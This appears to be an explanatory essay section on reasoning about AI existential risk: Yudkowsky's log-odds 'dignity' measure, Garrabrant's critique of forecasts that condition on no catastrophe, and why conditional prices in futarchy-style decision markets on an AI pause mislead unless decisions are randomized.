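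### Measuring progress in log odds

Yudkowsky measured dignity by the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival. Each doubling of the odds counts as one bit, whether it raises the chance from 1% to 2% or from 50% to 67%. This lets pessimists and optimists agree on how much a project helped without agreeing on how likely survival is. It also gives pessimists a reason to value small improvements without pretending they will be enough.

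One commenter objected that maximising log odds can lead to the wrong choice. Suppose one project would give humanity a 4% chance of survival, while another would give it either 1% or 9%, with equal probability. The second is better because its average chance is 5%, but its average log odds correspond to only 3.1%. Yudkowsky replied that log odds are a short-term guide for people who expect many more opportunities to improve their chances, much as a gambler with many bets ahead stakes only part of the money each time. He agreed that the probability is what counts in the long run.

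Ladish accepted most of Yudkowsky's strategy but thought that talk of dying would discourage people. A leading alignment researcher had told Ladish that their motivation had suffered from Yudkowsky's constant message that every plan would fail. Other commenters preferred Yudkowsky's version because "outs" could too easily become an excuse for comfortable assumptions. The best reply may combine the two views, since people who have already absorbed the warning might do better work if they think about outs from day to day.

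### Assuming that no catastrophe comes first

Forecasters sometimes put a hopeful assumption into their question, for example by asking when AGI will arrive if civilisation does not collapse first. Garrabrant (2018) argues in *Don’t Condition on no Catastrophes* that this is usually the wrong question. He imagines Alice, who thinks that without a nuclear war, AGI would be equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 100 years. She also thinks that without AGI, a nuclear war that destroys humanity would be equally likely at any time in the same period, and whichever comes first prevents the other.

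If Alice ignores nuclear war, her median date for AGI is 50 years away. If she conditions on no nuclear war before AGI, the median is about 29 years away. Garrabrant gives 33, which is the mean. The median falls because a world where AGI would arrive in year 10 has a 90% chance of avoiding war until then, while one where it would arrive in year 90 has a 10% chance. Conditioning removes most of the late dates, although Alice has learned nothing that should make her expect faster progress in AI.

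A commenter's example shows how strange the results can be. Suppose people will reach another planet in 50 years if all goes well, but there is a 50% chance of a disaster that delays them. A 20-year delay would make the average forecast 60 years, and a 100-year delay would make it 100 years. But if the disaster is bad enough to count as a catastrophe, the question excludes it and the forecast falls back to 50 years.

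Garrabrant's alternative is to replace each future that ends in catastrophe with another that reached the same date without catastrophe or AGI. If one of Alice's futures has a nuclear war in year 40, she replaces it with one that has had neither war nor AGI by year 40, continues from there, and repeats this until she reaches a future where AGI comes first. The median is then 50 years again. Another commenter pointed out that the result is harder to interpret if the same events affect both dates, as when international tension speeds up AI development and also makes war more likely. It may then be simpler to ask Alice what she would expect if war were impossible.

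The distinction also matters for decisions. If a treaty made nuclear war impossible, Alice should expect AGI in about 50 years. Someone who mistook the conditional forecast of 29 years for the forecast under the treaty would think the treaty brings AGI forward by about two decades.

### Why a conditional price is not the effect of an action

Decision markets have the same problem. Such a market might let people bet separately on whether humanity succeeds if governments pause AI development and whether it succeeds if they do not. Once governments decide, the market refunds all bets on the option they rejected. Under Hanson's futarchy, governments would choose the option with the higher price.

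Suppose half of all worlds look alarming and half look calm. A pause adds 10 points to the chance of success in both, but governments are much more likely to pause when things look alarming:

| World | Success without a pause | Success with a pause | Chance that governments pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming | 5% | 15% | 90% |
| Calm | 40% | 50% | 10% |

Most pauses happen in alarming worlds, so the probability of success given a pause is 0.9 × 15% + 0.1 × 50% = 18.5%. The probability given no pause is 36.5%. Traders who cannot tell which kind of world they are in should set prices close to these figures, and a government that followed the prices would reject a pause that helps in both kinds of world. No trader could make money by betting against the prices, because they are accurate conditional probabilities. This selection problem is behind the blogger Dynomight's objection to futarchy.

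If traders knew everything the government knew, the problem would disappear. In an alarming world the prices would be 15% and 5%, and in a calm one 50% and 40%, so a pause would be 10 points ahead in each. But governments often act on secret intelligence. If the prices determined the decision, that intelligence wouldn't affect it, although a trader might still treat the choice as evidence of what other traders know.

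Hanson's remedy is to randomize decisions. If a coin toss determined whether to pause, pauses would be equally common in alarming and calm worlds. The price would be 32.5% with a pause and 22.5% without, which gives the correct difference of 10 points. The market must refund all bets on decisions that were not random. If it paid out on every decision, 64% of decisions would have to be random just to make the two prices equal.

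Randomising means that governments must sometimes carry out the worse option. If they toss a coin for 10% of decisions, they reject a helpful pause in 5% of cases, which lowers the average chance of success by half a point compared with always pausing. Tossing a coin for only 1% of decisions reduces that to a twentieth of a point, but then the market refunds 99% of bets. A trader who could make $50 by correcting a price would expect to make only 50 cents, and might have to wait decades for it.

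Traders must also believe that the government would act on the coin toss. A government willing to pause AI development on that basis would be so unusual that its success rate might be a poor guide to how other governments would do. Randomising is much more practical for small, frequent decisions. For example, a funder could choose some grants by lottery from a shortlist and let people bet on how much each grant would achieve.

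The estimate for the pause campaign depends on the same distinction, because it was based on extra pauses succeeding as often as those that would have happened anyway. In the earlier example with unusually capable governments, if the extra pauses happened in random hard worlds that would otherwise have had none, only about 2.6% of them would succeed. The campaign would then add 0.0012 instead of 0.0049, barely more than the project for easy worlds. But if all the extra pauses happened under capable governments, and success without a pause were equally rare under every government, the campaign would add 0.0059. So one would need to know which governments the campaign was likely to persuade before choosing it.
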